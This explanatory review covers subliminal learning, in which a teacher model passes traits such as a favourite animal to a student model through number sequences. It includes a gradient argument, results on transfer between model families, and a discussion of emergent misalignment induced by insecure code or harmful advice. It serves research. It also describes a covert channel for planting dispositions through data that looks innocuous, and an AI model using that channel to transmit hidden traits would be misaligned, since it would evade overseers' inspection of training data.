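In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a disposition to another through lists of numbers. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. After discarding any output that contained something other than numbers, they fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student often acquired the teacher's preference when both started from the same model, but generally did not when they started from different models.

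*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares two students fine-tuned on a million number sequences written by a Qwen2.5-7B model that was instructed to love cats. The student that started from the same Qwen model named cats as its favorite animal in 57% to 80% of answers. The student that started from Llama-3.1-8B did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting used one seed.

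Skills can also transfer through unrelated training data when the teacher and student share a base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters in words answered unrelated instructions. Training on those answers improved letter counting in a student with the same base model. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student.

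### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud's team explained the effect with an argument about gradients, which the two-weight model, w1·x1 + w2·x2, can illustrate. Suppose a teacher and a student both start with weights (1, 1). Training the teacher on the input (1, 0) moves its weights to (1.2, 1). The trait is the resulting rise in its answer on that input, from 1 to 1.2.

The student trains only on the unrelated input (1, 1), for which the teacher now outputs 2.2 and the student outputs 2. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights equally, to (1.1, 1.1). The student's output on (1, 0) therefore rises to 1.1, though it was not trained on that input.

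If the student starts at (0, 2.5) instead, its answer on (1, 1) is 2.5, which is too high, so training lowers both weights by 0.15. Its answer on (1, 0) then falls from 0 to −0.15, farther from the teacher's.

For a larger network, let d be the teacher's small change in weights, and let J be the table of how strongly each output on the unrelated inputs responds to each weight. Just after the teacher's change, its outputs differ from the student's by about J·d. If the student reduces the squared difference with learning rate η, its first step s satisfies

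d·s = η·‖J·d‖².

The right side is a positive number times a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change. If the teacher changed by reducing some loss, a small enough student step that partly matches the teacher's change also reduces that loss. If the teacher's change doesn't affect the unrelated outputs, J·d is zero and the student learns nothing.

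If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, their outputs differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, and these differences can dominate the training signal. The same weight may also have a different function in each network. The formula no longer applies in either case.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud's team that is close to the theory. The teacher and student are small networks with the usual outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no task of their own. After the teacher learns to recognize digits, the student trains on random noise images to copy only the teacher's extra outputs. Its training includes no digits or labels, yet it acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognize digits if the two networks started with the same weights.

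The proof covers only the first small step from the shared start. It does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far (*Quantum Subliminal Learning*, 2026). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific account for language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. The vector affects the numbers in ways specific to each model. When they added OLMo's trait vectors to its activations, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same instructions.

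### Transfer between different models

Cloud's results suggested that subliminal learning might require the teacher and student to share a starting point, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point is not necessary. They tested teachers and students that shared only some parts of their pretraining, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models with a billion.

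Each student trained on number sequences from a teacher with a favorite animal. The table shows how many students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. For those students, it also shows the median increase over the matching control, in percentage points.

| What teacher and student share | Pythia, students above all controls | Pythia, median increase | OLMo, students above all controls | OLMo, median increase |
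|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

"Pretraining data" refers to the dataset itself for the OLMo models, but to the order of the data for the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same dataset.

Models passed traits to each other through numbers in every condition, but the transfer was far stronger when they shared the whole pretrained model. Sharing only the random initial weights helped somewhat in Pythia and not in OLMo. Sharing the finished base model therefore matters most, and two models that start pretraining with identical weights can still lose most of their ability to pass on traits this way.

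This ability also changed during pretraining. In the Pythia models, transfer between copies of the same checkpoint was weak until late in the run, then rose sharply at a time that varied between models. Testing one checkpoint could therefore miss a susceptibility that appears later in the run. Some checkpoints also worked better as teachers than as students.

Transfer between models was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of from numbers. It occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. But these probabilities include the teacher's preference for the animal's name, even when the name never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training signal, there was almost no transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. Much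 of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary imitation of visible preferences. Draganov and colleagues reported transfer across model families through filtered natural-language text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is even within one model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). With one LoRA setting, a Qwen student's rate of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but was only 12.9% without that prompt. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer after fine-tuning all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA is not necessary for the effect.

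### Shared starts and independent training

Fine-tuning can give a model a disposition that is never mentioned in its training data, as in emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, copies of one base model can acquire the same disposition from different data, because the base model already links reckless advice in one subject to reckless behavior in others. In subliminal learning, a copy fine-tuned on numbers that another copy generated can acquire that copy's trait, because the same small changes in weights have the same side effects in both. The agreement in both cases depends on what the copies inherited from their base model.

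Such agreement is weak evidence about models that were pretrained separately. Syed found no specific direction that carried over between model families, and training on number sequences transferred traits much less strongly between different models. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point can also disagree, as the copies of BERT did on sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

Emergent misalignment recurs across model families, which is better evidence for a more general tendency. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because developers train on overlapping text and teach their models similar standards of behavior. The families also differ in size, design and data, so differences in their misalignment rates do not show how much the pretraining seed contributes.

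A more direct test would be to pretrain one model several times with different seeds, fine-tune each version on the same harmful data, and compare their answers to unrelated questions. Tang and colleagues used models pretrained with different seeds to study animal preferences, but their Pythia models are far smaller than those in which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code. Pretraining a model with more than 200 billion parameters repeatedly would be extremely expensive. Harmful advice induces misalignment in much smaller models, so using it as the fine-tuning data would make the experiment cheaper.
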